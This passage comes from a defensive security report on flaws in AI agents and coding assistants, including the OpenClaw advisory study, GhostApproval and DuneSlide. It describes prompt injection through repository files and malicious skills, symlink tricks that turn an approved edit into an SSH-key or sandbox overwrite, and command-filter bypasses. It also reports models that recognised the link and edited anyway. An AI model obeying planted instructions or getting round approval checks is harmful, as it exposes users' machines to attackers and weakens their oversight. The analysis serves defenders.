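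AIR calls the flaw "zero-click" because the agent can install the swapped code automatically, without the victim doing anything at the time of the attack. The victim must still have chosen the plugin earlier. AIR also says the flaw left millions of agents vulnerable. The company sells a plugin marketplace and a filter that it says were unaffected, which is a reason to read its larger claims with some care.

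According to AIR's report, a marketplace could blunt the branch-name trick by accepting only hosts that reject branch names shaped like hashes, which in practice means GitHub. For Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, the attack therefore works only if the plugin's repository is somewhere other than GitHub. These agents officially support other hosts, so the flaw is real, but probably far fewer people have such a plugin installed than use the agents. Gemini CLI's version of the mistake has no such limit, and Google does not intend to fix it.

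Digital Matters compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on 27 September 2026.

| Agent | Patch status | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released 16 June | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR on 17 June, but the release notes do not mention it |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 | OpenAI's changelog lists a check on plugin commits, and AIR verified the fix on 12 August |
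| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | The changelog has no entry for such a check |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned | Google told AIR on 4 August that it was retiring the product |

Google had moved consumer users from Gemini CLI to its replacement, Antigravity CLI, in June. For anyone still running Gemini CLI with plugins, moving to another agent is the only lasting fix. Copilot users with plugins from outside GitHub have to rely on precautions. Digital Matters recommends controlling who can add plugin sources and checking which repositories the pinned plugins come from.

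Digital Matters also found no CVE for the flaw, and cites a report that none of the four vendors had published an advisory by 18 September. That makes it harder to manage than the AWS flaw, although the repair is small. Companies often use scanners that compare their installed software with lists of CVEs, and those scanners can't detect a flaw that has no CVE. Someone who read Anthropic's release notes to decide whether to update would have seen items about dropped connections and scrolling. Plugin4Shell would also be missing from any dataset built from CVE records, so counts based on those datasets leave out at least one reliable flaw that affected four major products.

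### Flowise: six months between the patch and the first known attacks

Researchers found and reported the flaws discussed so far. Attackers have also exploited model-independent flaws in agent software, and Flowise is a well-documented case.

Flowise lets people build agents by connecting blocks on a screen. One block, CustomMCP, connects an agent to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, using settings the user types in. Flowise should have treated those settings as data, but it ran them as JavaScript without a security check, according to threatroad's *Your AI Agent Has More Access Than Your Employees*. Without involving the agent's model, an attacker who could submit settings could run commands on the server and read or change its files, with all the privileges of the Flowise program.

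The flaw, CVE-2025-59528, has the maximum CVSS score, 10.0. Threatroad says the attacker needs an API token, a kind of password for programs. That fits poorly with the score, because CVSS gives 10.0 only to flaws that require no privileges. If an attacker does need a token, a server with well-guarded tokens is much safer than one that accepts requests from anybody. An operator who isn't sure should assume the attacker needs no token and install the patch.

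Flowise released that patch in version 3.0.6 in September 2025. More than six months after the flaw became public, the security company VulnCheck saw what it described as the first attempts to exploit it, according to SecurityWeek. Threatroad reports that they came from a single address on the satellite internet service Starlink. There may have been earlier attacks that VulnCheck could not see, and the attempts it saw may not have succeeded.

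VulnCheck counted between 12,000 and 15,000 Flowise servers reachable from the internet, but it was unclear how many still ran a vulnerable version. If one in ten did, an attacker would have 1,200 to 1,500 targets. A reliable flaw makes it easier to attack that many servers, because a program can send the same request to all of them and each vulnerable one should respond in the same way. An attacker using prompt injection would have to deal with different models, instructions and tools on each server, and would often not know why an attempt had failed.

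The Flowise and AWS cases also show that how easily a flaw can be fixed depends partly on who has to apply the fix. AWS changed its own servers, which protected every customer of the managed service at once. Flowise had a patch available for half a year, but each operator had to install it. Operators of old Flowise servers were at greater risk six months after the patch's release than on the day it came out, because by then somebody was looking for such servers, even though a vendor could reasonably have considered the flaw dealt with once the patch was released.

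### Langflow: attacks within a day

Operators may have much less than six months before attackers exploit a flaw. Langflow, another visual tool for building agents, had a flaw (CVE-2025-3248) that let anyone who could reach the server run code on it without logging in. A function meant to check whether code was valid ran parts of that code while checking it. The flaw became public in April 2025. About four weeks later, on 5 May, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added it to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited.

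A second Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-33017, became public on 17 March 2026. It also let strangers run code without logging in, this time through a feature for sharing agents publicly. Sysdig, a cloud security company, saw the first attempts to exploit it about 20 hours after the disclosure, and the US agency added it to the list later that month.

All three flaws let an attacker run code on a server, and none depends on a model, so reliability does not explain why attackers took 20 hours in one case and more than six months in another. Langflow may have been more attractive because it required no login. Attackers may also have become faster, or earlier attacks on Flowise may have gone unnoticed. Three cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

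For operators, the shortest interval matters most. An organisation that installs updates once a month would have been too late for the 2026 Langflow flaw, even if a perfect patch had been available on the first day. Limiting its Langflow server to connections from its own network would have protected it, and it could have done that before anyone knew about the flaw.

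## OpenClaw's 470 security advisories: where one agent platform failed

OpenClaw, the agent that Zhang and colleagues audited with code scanners, has had hundreds of flaws, enough to show which parts of an agent fail most often. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts 470 security advisories about it, dated from 31 January to 15 April 2026. An advisory is a notice that describes a vulnerability and usually names the version that fixes it. Only 11 of the 470, or 2.3 per cent, concern the text that the model reads. That share depends heavily on what a project accepts as a bug, so it is weak evidence that prompt injection is a minor problem for agents.

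### OpenClaw's parts and the study's two axes

OpenClaw takes instructions through messaging apps. The project began in November 2025 as Clawdbot, became Moltbot after a trademark dispute, and was renamed OpenClaw on 29 January 2026. Within weeks it had more than 200,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub. This popularity attracted many security researchers before the project had a mature process for handling their reports.

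A message to the agent arrives through Telegram, Slack or another of 15 supported platforms. The platform's adapter checks whether the sender is on an allowlist, then passes the message to the gateway, a central server that connects the other parts. The agent runtime builds a prompt from the message, the earlier conversation and any installed skills, and sends it to the model. If the model's response includes a command to run on the user's machine, the gateway forwards it to a separate process there, which applies the command policy. Commands can also run inside a Docker container, a common kind of sandbox.

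The study's first axis is the attack surface, the part of OpenClaw where an attacker can get in. The second is the stage of the attack. Five of the six stages (initial access, execution, credential access, privilege escalation and impact) come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Suwansathit and colleagues added the sixth, context manipulation, in which the attacker changes what the model reads to get the output they want. They counted the advisories for each surface, but for each stage they only marked which surfaces an attacker could use, so the study has no count of advisories that involve context manipulation.

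### Where the advisories fell

| Attack surface | What it covers | February 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Logins and traffic between OpenClaw's parts | 40 (21.1%) | 121 (25.7%) |
| Message channels | Checks on who is writing to the agent | 35 (18.4%) | 119 (25.3%) |
| Command policy | Which commands may run | 46 (24.2%) | 77 (16.4%) |
| Tool dispatch | Carrying out file, browser and command requests | 40 (21.1%) | 69 (14.7%) |
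| Container boundary | The Docker sandbox | 17 (8.9%) | 39 (8.3%) |
| Plugins and skills | Installing and loading add-ons | 7 (3.7%) | 28 (6.0%) |
| Model context | Everything the model reads | 5 (2.6%) | 11 (2.3%) |
| Host operating system | The user's files, shell and network | 0 | 3 (0.6%) |
| Model provider | The connection to the model | 0 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Other agents | Messages between agents | 0 | 1 (0.2%) |
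| Total | | 190 | 470 |

The gateway has the most advisories overall and the most rated critical or high, with 7 critical and 47 high. The container boundary has 2 critical and 14 high. These serious flaws make up 45 per cent of the gateway's advisories and 41 per cent of the container boundary's, so a flaw is about as likely to be serious in either place, and the gateway has more serious flaws mostly because it has more advisories. In Zhang and colleagues' sample from the same project, a third of all flaws were high or critical.

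In February the command policy had the most advisories of any surface. By April it had 31 more but had dropped to third, because the gateway and the message channels together gained 165. Someone who set priorities from the February table would have ranked the surfaces differently in April, although much of the code with the new flaws was presumably already there in February.

Part of the reason is who was looking for flaws. The advisories came in three waves: 73 up to 16 February, 150 in the rest of that month, and 247 from March to mid-April. AISLE, a security company, found 15 of the first 73 with an automated AI system that analyses code. Such a tool finds the kinds of mistake it can recognise in source code, and one prolific finder can noticeably shift the share of each kind in a small sample.

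### Allowlists of names that anyone could take

Of the 35 channel advisories in the February set, 13 covered flaws in which OpenClaw accepted a changeable name as proof of who sent a message. Messaging platforms usually also give each account a permanent identifier. On Nextcloud Talk, OpenClaw checked that identifier against the allowlist but also accepted a matching display name, so anyone on the platform could give the agent instructions by changing their display name to one on the list. The Telegram adapter had a similar flaw with usernames, which people can give up and others can then claim.

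These mixed attacks are still reliable, because the model only has to do its normal job of following instructions from someone the harness has identified as trusted.

The fixes mostly removed code. OpenClaw's tests had confirmed that matching by username worked, and the Telegram fix reversed one of them so that it now confirms that such matching fails. The maintainers also had to write a tool that converts usernames in existing allowlists to permanent identifiers, because the fix would otherwise have locked out legitimate users.

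The same mistake recurred because each adapter had its own identity check. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared check would have prevented all 13 flaws. A related flaw lasted into the summer. According to NixOS, a Linux distribution that tracks flaws in the software it packages, OpenClaw versions before 2026.6.6 could accept a WhatsApp group's identifier where the allowlist was meant to identify a sender with extra privileges.

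### A command filter that worked from text

The command policy lets a user list programs that the agent may run without asking. To apply the list, OpenClaw has to know what a command will do, and it tried to predict this from the command's text. The text alone isn't enough, because the shell (the program that runs commands) rewrites it before starting anything, and the program it starts then interprets its own arguments.

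Suwansathit and colleagues describe three bypasses that OpenClaw patched between 22 and 24 February. One used line continuation, in which the shell removes a line break and joins the text on either side. OpenClaw's parser didn't join the text, so it found nothing wrong with the separate pieces. The shell then joined them into a command that the filter had never checked.

Another flaw involved BusyBox, a single program that contains many small tools, including a shell. When a user chose to always allow a command, OpenClaw stored the program's location. For programs that launch other programs, it was supposed to store the launched program's location instead, but its list of launchers left out BusyBox. A user who approved one harmless use of BusyBox's shell had therefore approved anything the agent later ran through it.

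The last concerned a standard tool for sorting lines of text. OpenClaw treated the tool as safe except for one option, which can make it start another program, and its filter blocked only the option's full name. Like many Unix tools, the sorting tool also accepts shortened option names, so a shortened form passed the filter and worked the same way.

The three bugs were in different pieces of code and needed separate fixes. The BusyBox fix required a new function for recognising programs of that type. In all three, the code assumed that a command's text identifies what will run. Each patch corrected one case, but the filter still relied on predicting from the text what would run, so another unusual feature of a shell or program could defeat it again.

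OpenClaw had several flaws in how it approved commands. Versions up to 2026.2.21-2 had a flaw in permanent approvals for launcher programs, according to OSV's *GHSA-6j27-pc5c-m8w8* (2026). (OSV is a public vulnerability database, and GHSA codes identify advisories on GitHub.) The maintainers patched such approvals again in late March, according to GitHub's *GHSA-p4x4-2r7f-wjxg* (2026). Corgea's *OpenClaw's POSIX node system.run safe-bin allowlist could be widened by shell expansion* describes how the filter approved an argument that the shell then expanded into several words, one of which could name a file.

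Corgea's *OpenClaw* entry on CVE-2026-53848 describes another case, in which the filter checked only the inner command, even though the launcher around it also ran and had side effects of its own. This was the reverse of the BusyBox mistake, where the filter checked only the outer program.

Suwansathit and colleagues suggest running approved programs directly, without a shell. With no shell to rewrite the text, the line-joining and expansion problems would stop. This would not by itself stop the other two February bypasses, where the program does the interpreting. For those, a filter can reject anything it doesn't recognise, as OpenClaw's now does with unknown options to the tools it treats as safe. A sandbox is stronger because it limits what a running program can reach, whatever the command looked like. It applies when the operation runs, as do the database permissions that fixed the LlamaIndex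 flaw.

OpenClaw's maintainers partly accept this. Their *Security trust model* calls command approvals "guardrails for operator intent" and recommends sandboxing and separate machines where a strong boundary is needed.

### From a tool call to the user's machine

In the study's main example of combined flaws, an attacker first steals the gateway's token, a password that OpenClaw's parts present when they connect. A tool that lets the agent contact the gateway accepted any address, so a tool call could connect to an attacker's server and send it the token. The code for outgoing messages had the same flaw. The gateway also let anyone with the token change the list of approved commands, so the attacker could add a program to the list and have it run on the user's machine.

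Each omission is understandable on its own. The tool's programmers assumed that callers would supply only safe addresses, and the gateway's programmers assumed that anyone allowed to run commands could also be trusted to edit the approvals.

Suwansathit and colleagues rate the separate flaws as moderate or high in one place and moderate in another. Public databases rate them higher. OSV's *GHSA-g6q9-8fvw-f7rf* (2026) rates the address flaw 7.6 (high). Averlon's *GHSA-gv46-4xfq-jv58* rates the approval flaw 10, the maximum, and notes that the attacker must first be able to log in to the gateway.

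The approval flaw was already critical if the attacker had a token, and the address flaw supplied one. Combining them changed what the attacker needed more than it changed the severity. The attacker no longer needed a login, only a way to make the agent call one particular tool. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-26322* (2026) says that in typical setups only logged-in operators and trusted automation can do this, and that it is "not a drive-by issue" for strangers on the internet. A prompt injection might cause the call indirectly, which would make the whole chain a mixed attack.

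For the first step, the study cites an advisory for a different flaw, OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), which has a score of 8.8. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26322* (2026) links the fix that the study describes to the 7.6 advisory. The cited flaw was in OpenClaw's browser control page, which took a gateway address from a link and sent the token there as soon as the page loaded. An attacker could steal the token this way if a user clicked the link, without the model doing anything.

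A later advisory better shows how a moderate flaw becomes worse in combination. According to GitLab's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026), a prompt-injected model with access to a tool reserved for the owner could change protected settings, including the sandbox policy and the gateway's login rules. The severity is medium, partly because a stranger can't use the flaw remotely without such a model. But an attacker who used it to loosen the sandbox would make any later injection more harmful, and the change would remain after the original message was gone.

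OpenClaw fixed both the address check and the approval check, and either fix alone would have broken the token chain. Suwansathit and colleagues doubt that local patches are enough, since the next chain may use different parts. They recommend a single policy check for requests that cross from one part to another, covering both who started the request and what it will do.

### A malicious skill outside the command policy

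OpenClaw users can install skills from ClawHub, a public registry. One skill there, yahoofinance, supposedly fetched stock data. Its instructions listed a helper program as a requirement and included directions for getting it. OpenClaw loaded these instructions into the model's context with the same standing as the user's own, and the agent passed them on to users, who installed malware if they followed them.

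The command policy had no effect because the user, not the agent, ran the program. This follows the detailed account in the body of the study, although the abstract describes the malware as running "entirely within the LLM context". The skill's own files contained no malicious program for a scanner to find. The Windows instructions linked to an encrypted archive hosted elsewhere, and the Mac instructions linked to a page with a disguised command.

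This attack is model-dependent, since a harness with no bugs would also have loaded the skill. But the model only had to tell the user that a tool had a prerequisite, which is an ordinary way to help. It was less certain that the user would comply.

Suwansathit and colleagues recommend reviewing skills before publication, signing them cryptographically, and labelling third-party text so that the model can tell it from the user's instructions. Signing would not have stopped yahoofinance, because a signature only shows that nobody has altered a skill since its author published it, and yahoofinance's author was the attacker. Review is more promising. ClawHub now checks skills automatically, but its May report on one skill, *Audit OpenClaw Security* (2026), notes that the checker does not run the skill. A month later, Fadilpašić (2026), in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*, reported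 another batch of malicious skills, including two that steal data from Macs.

### What the 2.3 per cent leaves out

Most prompt injections against OpenClaw would never become advisories. In February 2026 OpenClaw's security policy listed "Prompt injection attacks" as out of scope. A later version narrowed the exclusion to injections that don't get past a permission, login or sandbox check, and the maintainers now close reports of these without action. OpenClaw's trust page still puts prompt injection first in a list of risks and says of the security programme that "Nothing is out of scope", which is hard to reconcile with the policy.

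According to OpenClaw, commands run on the user's machine without approval prompts by default, and this is not a vulnerability by itself. Suppose a stranger's email causes the model to issue a harmful command. With the default settings, the command runs and there is no bug to report. If the user has turned on the command policy, the same email might still succeed through a parsing error, which would count as a command-policy flaw. Under this rule, only the second case can appear in the table, although the damage is the same in both.

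The context advisories that the study describes are mostly mistakes in how the harness builds the prompt. OpenClaw inserted Slack channel descriptions, headers from error logs, the names of linked resources and folder names into the prompt, even though an attacker might have written them. In another case, a message from one agent reached a second agent looking exactly like an instruction from the user. The maintainers could fix these flaws because each had a specific cause in the code, unlike an attack through an ordinary malicious email, which the agent reads because the user asked it to.

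Attacks through the model's context can also involve flaws that the study counts under other surfaces. Its chart marks context manipulation as possible on five surfaces, including message channels and plugins. These five have 161 advisories, or 34 per cent of the total. That share is too high as an estimate of the flaws involved in such attacks, because many of the 161 concern other things, such as passwords appearing in logs. It also leaves out flaws that an attacker can reach only after manipulating the model. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), published after the study's cut-off, describes a prompt-injected model that could rewrite protected settings. Its CWE type is missing authorisation, which does not show that prompt injection was involved.

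The other totals have weaknesses too. One cause can produce several advisories. OSV's *GHSA-48wf-g7cp-gr3m* (2026) and OSV's *GHSA-796m-2973-wc5q* (2026) concern the same option of one launcher program. Databases sometimes withdraw duplicates, as GitLab's *Advisories for Nuget/Openclaw package* shows. Severity also depends on the scoring version. OSV's *GHSA-7f4q-9rqh-x36p* (2026) rates one flaw 7.8 (high) under CVSS version 3 and 5.1 (medium) under version 4.

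Advisories also don't cover everything that goes wrong in use. The malicious yahoofinance skill became known through an ordinary GitHub issue, and a malicious skill isn't a bug in OpenClaw. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) looks for evidence of such problems in Reddit discussions and GitHub issues, where people also describe misconfigured agents and the workarounds they use. The maintainers write that most failures are cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". They give no figures, but they see many of the reports that never become advisories.

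The 2.3 per cent is therefore the share of OpenClaw's accepted bug reports that concerned the model's context. It doesn't measure how often prompt injection happens or how much harm it does. Based on the larger numbers, a developer building a similar agent could reasonably start by reviewing how the gateway checks logins and how each adapter identifies senders.

### Counts and redesigns since April 2026

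Zhang and colleagues counted 602 advisories by 15 May, a month after the study's cut-off. If both teams counted the same way, about 4.4 new advisories appeared each day in that month, down from 5.4 a day between March and mid-April.

Other totals are lower because they count different things. In March, *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking* (Gooding, 2026) reported that OpenClaw had published over 200 advisories in three weeks, only some of which had CVE numbers. By June, Radical Notion's tracker, *npm openclaw Vulnerabilities*, listed 401 CVE records. Eleven had a public exploit, and none was on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

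Neither total measures how many people are exposed. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, cites reports of more than 500,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet, with over 15,000 of them (about 3 per cent) open to known flaws that let an attacker run code. OpenClaw's policy also lists public internet exposure as out of scope, so running it this way would not count as a vulnerability.

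The maintainers have redesigned at least one of the weak checks. OpenClaw used to protect sensitive settings with a list of settings the model could not change. The list fell behind as developers added new settings, and the model could change any that were missing from it. Version 2026.4.23 instead lets the model change only a few named settings, so new settings are protected by default.

OpenClaw's February repair of the Docker sandbox did not go as far. Until then, OpenClaw passed the container's settings straight to Docker, including any that gave the sandbox access to the user's files. The fix, which added 691 lines, blocks a list of sensitive folders. This closes the known holes, but like the old settings list, the new list covers only what someone thought to include.

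OpenClaw 2.0 followed in August. It added shared cloud sessions and a rebuilt browser app (Pogorelec, 2026, *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*). ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), which summarises an article in The Register, reports that its new sandbox for untrusted code is off by default and its new store for passwords and keys is unencrypted.

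In September OpenClaw published the results of an audit by the security company Trail of Bits. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports 24 confirmed flaws: 2 high severity, 16 medium and 6 low. None was critical, which is encouraging, though one audit can't show that no critical flaws remain. Some resembled the flaws from the spring. Permissions did not always carry over from one step of a request to the next, a kind of problem that a single policy check should prevent. In other cases OpenClaw checked one resource or action and then used another, much as the command filter had approved one command and the shell had run a different one. On 26 September, five days after ClawBeat's summary, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026) listed another high-severity flaw, a missing authorisation check in the Slack adapter.

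## GhostApproval: when the approved action is not the one that runs

OpenClaw's command filter sometimes approved one command while the shell ran another. Many agents also ask the user to approve an action before it runs, but the user can judge only what the prompt shows. On 8 July 2026 the security company Wiz published GhostApproval, a group of flaws in six coding assistants: Amazon Q Developer, Anthropic's Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Google Antigravity and Windsurf. In several of these assistants, a user could approve an edit to a harmless-looking settings file and the assistant would change a sensitive file elsewhere on the machine.

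### A settings file that was really a link

A symbolic link is a file that holds only the location of another file or folder. When a program opens the link, the operating system normally opens that file or folder instead. Developers use links to let two projects share one large folder, for example. Git stores links in repositories, so a stranger's repository can include one that points outside the project.

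Wiz's *GhostApproval* describes a test repository containing a link named project_settings.json. The link led to the file that lists which keys can be used to log in to the user's machine over SSH, a standard system for remote access. The repository also contained instructions for the assistant to add a line containing the attacker's key to the settings file. When the user asked the assistant to set up the project, it read the instructions and edited what looked like a settings file. The operating system followed the link and added the key to the login list, so the attacker could log in without a password.

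The attacker would still need to reach the machine over a network, and many laptops don't accept remote logins. But Wiz also got Augment to write to the shell's startup file, which runs whenever the user opens a terminal. That version of the attack needs no outside connection. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports no evidence that anyone has used GhostApproval in a real attack.

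### Following the link and hiding where it leads

Wiz identifies two types of weakness. The first, CWE-61, is following a symbolic link without checking where it goes. Before writing, the harness should work out the file's real location and compare it with the project folder. The second, CWE-451, is misrepresenting critical information in the interface. When Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity prompted the user, they showed the link's name but not its destination.

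The approval prompt sometimes omitted relevant information that appeared in the model's reasoning. In one test, Claude Code's written reasoning identified the file as "a symbolic link to the Claude settings file", but the user was asked only whether to edit project_settings.json. The harness apparently took that name from the tool call, so the prompt didn't include the model's observation.

Three of the assistants had a worse problem because they wrote changes to disk without waiting for approval. Windsurf showed its Accept and Reject buttons only after writing the change, so the attacker's key was already in place by the time the user could reject the edit and undo it. Amazon Q also wrote first and then offered an Undo button. Augment offered no way to approve or undo the change. Augment also followed links when reading files. When Wiz put fake AWS credentials outside the project and asked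 whether the project contained any AWS keys, Augment displayed the fake ones in the chat.

The main weakness in those three products is that they ask for approval too late or not at all, which a more accurate prompt would not fix. They need to ask before writing and also check where the link goes.

### A mixed attack with a person in the middle

GhostApproval is a mixed attack because it would fail if either the model refused the edit or the harness blocked writes outside the project. The model has to attempt the edit, but coding assistants routinely add lines to settings files when setup instructions call for it. Once it does, the harness never catches that the write is outside the project, because it doesn't check the path.

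In products that ask before writing, the attack also depends on the user. If the model attempts the edit with probability *m*, and the user then approves it with probability *u*, the attack succeeds with probability *m* × *u*. Wiz published no success rates, but with invented values of 0.9 for *m* and 0.8 for *u*, the attack would work 72 per cent of the time. In a product that writes before asking, *u* doesn't matter, so the attack would work 90 per cent of the time. Users will probably approve the edit if the prompt shows a routine change to a settings file.

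Showing the real destination would lower *u*, though not to zero, because people who approve dozens of requests a day don't read all of them carefully. Refusing every write outside the project would stop the attack whatever the user did, but it would break legitimate links. That may be why Wiz recommends a clear warning rather than a ban.

A more cautious model might lower *m*, but it seems unwise to rely on that. In Wiz's tests, the models in Claude Code, Amazon Q and Augment all identified the link or its target and went ahead anyway.

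### Three fixes, two silences and a rejection

| Product | First reported (2026) | Position when Wiz published on 8 July | CVE listed by Wiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | 5 March | Fixed on 27 May | CVE-2026-12958 |
| Google Antigravity | 26 February | Fixed on 22 May | Pending |
| Cursor | 27 February | Fixed in version 3.0 | CVE-2026-50549 |
| Augment | 12 February | Acknowledged, no fix | None |
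| Windsurf | 2 March | Acknowledged on 23 June, no fix | None |
| Claude Code | 14 February | Rejected on 15 February | None |

Amazon's fix reaches most users automatically. *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* (Mascellino, 2026) could only advise developers using Augment and Windsurf to watch for updates.

Anthropic closed the report as "informative", a label for reports that a company does not treat as vulnerabilities. Wiz later found that Claude Code versions from 2.1.173 onwards worked out where links led and warned users before writing to sensitive files. On 7 July, Anthropic told Wiz that it had added the warning after an internal review and shipped it in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before the report. By that account, the warning was not a quiet fix prompted by the report, although it had looked like one.

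The two accounts are hard to reconcile because Wiz lists version 2.1.42 as affected, which is later than 2.1.32. The early warning may not have covered the kind of link that Wiz tested, or it may have appeared but been easy to miss. Wiz printed Anthropic's statement without resolving the discrepancy.

### Does approval make the user responsible?

Before Claude Code starts work in a folder, the user must confirm that they trust the folder. The user then approves the specific edit. Anthropic told Wiz that an attack that requires both decisions falls outside its threat model.

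There are good reasons for this position. A malicious repository can do harm without any AI agent, for instance through a build script the developer runs. No coding tool can make an untrustworthy project safe, and a vendor has to limit what it counts as a vulnerability. If every harmful action that a user approved counted as one, the approval prompt would have no purpose.

Wiz replied that informed consent requires accurate information. Someone who sees the name of a settings file has not agreed to change the list of people who can log in to their computer. Wiz doesn't claim to settle whether a tool should protect users from deceptive projects, but notes that "the majority of vendors" treated the flaw as a vulnerability and fixed it, though only half (three of six) had fixed it by then.

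Vendors' answers also depended on the details of the attack. Adversa AI's *SymJack* (May 2026) describes a similar attack on command-line coding agents. The agent asks to copy what looks like a video file, but the destination is a link to the agent's own settings, and the new settings run the attacker's code at the next restart. The approval prompt shows the copy command as written, so the user can't see that it will change the settings.

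Google fixed GhostApproval in Antigravity but declined this report about its command-line agents, describing the attack as users attacking themselves. OpenAI declined it for Codex because the user approves the copy. Anthropic also rejected it, but Adversa AI found better prompts in Claude Code a few weeks later. The improvement was partial because, for an SSH key outside the project, the prompt mentioned the sensitive folder only in the option to always allow access, where a user choosing a plain "Yes" could easily miss it.

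Anthropic's record partly supports both sides. In February 2026 it accepted a flaw in which a link let Claude Code read a file the user had explicitly forbidden, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026). Accepting it is consistent with Anthropic's answer to Wiz, because in that case the product broke a rule the user had set, whereas in GhostApproval the user gave approval.

An earlier advisory, GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), is harder to reconcile with that answer. When Claude Code asked users whether they trusted a new folder, it did not make clear that agreeing would let it execute files there without further confirmation. Anthropic rewrote the warning and published the problem as a vulnerability, even though every affected user had clicked "Yes, proceed". In that case, at least, Anthropic accepted that a yes to an unclear question was not enough.

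The dispute continued into the autumn. *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘* (송, 2026), a Korean news report from 17 November, covers a researcher's finding that Claude Code's VS Code extension still hid the destinations of symbolic links in version 2.1.322. The command-line version already showed them. The extension has more than 30 million installations. Anthropic again closed the researcher's report as informative, and reportedly answered that the approval prompt was sufficient and that the details it displayed were not part of the security control.

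The researcher asked why the extension requests approval for links that lead outside the project if trusting the folder already covers them. This is a strong objection, because if the details in a prompt don't matter for security, approving the prompt can't make the user responsible for them. The researcher also pointed out that a folder can change after the user trusts it. If an attacker takes over a colleague's account and adds a link to a shared repository, everyone else receives the link the next time they synchronise their copy.

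The trust question doesn't protect users against anything that runs before they answer it. Mascellino (2026), in *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust*, reported such a flaw in August. Cursor fixed it within three days and then closed the report as "informative", so the label doesn't reliably mean that a vendor found nothing to fix.

On balance, Wiz and the later researcher have the better argument about the prompt. Approving a prompt can reasonably make a user responsible for the action it described, but not for a different action that only the software could detect. Anthropic's position is stronger for harm that stays inside a folder the user chose to trust.

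### Which CVE belongs to Claude Code?

The official record doesn't support Forkast's report that Anthropic's product "was assigned CVE-2026-39861" for GhostApproval and that version 2.1.64 fixed it. The record, as republished by GCVE (2026), describes a different flaw and is dated 21 April, more than two months before Wiz publicly disclosed GhostApproval.

In that flaw, a program running inside Claude Code's sandbox could create a link to a place outside the project. Claude Code's file-writing code, which ran outside the sandbox, later followed the link without asking the user. Neither part could have written outside the project on its own. In GhostApproval, the link comes with the repository and the user does see a prompt. In its vulnerability database, Wiz describes CVE-2026-39861 as the sandbox flaw, and its GhostApproval table lists no CVE for Claude Code. Forkast seems to have conflated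 the two flaws, which both involve links in Claude Code.

Another flaw in the official records is easy to confuse with GhostApproval. *Breaking the Workspace Boundary* (Jha) describes how code in a malicious repository, running inside Claude Code's sandbox on a Mac, could get the trusted edit tool to overwrite a file that the sandbox had denied. After the permission check but before the write, the code changed where the file's path led. Anthropic's *Changelog* lists a fix for this kind of swap in version 2.1.251, and *Claude Code below 2.1.251 let code in its Bash sandbox* (rulestack, 2026) gives the identifier CVE-2026-88968 for what appears to be the same flaw.

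So the harness has to work out a link's destination before asking the user, and also make sure that it then writes to the file it checked, even if the link has changed in the meantime.

### DuneSlide: a shared CVE number and another reversal

Cursor's CVE, CVE-2026-50549, is confusing for a different reason. It appears both in Wiz's table and in *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026), which described a pair of flaws, also called DuneSlide, for the security company Cato Networks a week earlier.

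Cursor's version 2 ran terminal commands in a sandbox without asking the user, partly to avoid prompt fatigue. The sandbox let each command write to its working directory, the folder it runs in. This was normally the project folder, but the model could set a different one in its tool call, and Cursor would make that folder writable too. MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via agent-controlled working directory* (2026) is the official record of this flaw, CVE-2026-50548.

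The other flaw was in a check that most of the GhostApproval products lacked. Before writing a file, Cursor checked that the file's real location was inside the project. If it could not determine that location, for example because the target did not exist yet, it used the link's own location instead. The link was inside the project, so the write went ahead without approval. A safer check would have refused the write whenever it could not determine the real location.

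An attacker could use either flaw to overwrite the helper program that enforced the sandbox, so that later commands would run with all of the user's access. The user only had to make an ordinary request that led Cursor to read the attacker's text, for example in a web page or a result from a connected service. Ravia gives both flaws a CVSS score of 9.8. The score is 9.3 in the official records, which use the newer CVSS version 4, and both scores are rated critical.

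DuneSlide is a mixed attack like GhostApproval, but its steps are less ordinary. The attacker's text has to get the model to run a command in a folder outside the project or create a link whose destination Cursor can't resolve. A model might well refuse to do these things more often than it would refuse to edit a settings file, but the attack doesn't require a person to approve anything. Ravia reports no success rates, so it isn't clear which attack would work more often.

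Cursor rejected both reports on 23 February because its threat model did not cover misuse of connected tool servers, even standard ones. Three days later, Cato's researchers took the reports directly to Cursor's security team, which reopened them. Cursor fixed both flaws in version 3.0, released on 2 April. Different people had reviewed the same findings and changed the assessment from "out of scope" to "critical", so a vendor's first rejection is weak evidence that a flaw is minor.

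MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026), the official record for CVE-2026-50549, covers only the DuneSlide flaw, in which Cursor wrote files without approval. In Wiz's test of Cursor, however, the user saw the proposed change and clicked Accept. Version 3.0 fixed both behaviours, and Cursor may have regarded them as one mistake in handling symlinks. Cursor had rejected Adversa AI's report as a duplicate on similar grounds.

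Because the number is shared, a developer who reads only the official record would test what happens when the path check fails but might never test whether the approval prompt shows where a link leads.

### Five advisories in four days

Five more advisories about coding agents and a toolkit for building them appeared between 13 and 16 October 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten*, sees one pattern in all five: when the agent decides whether something may run without asking the user, it checks something other than what finally runs.

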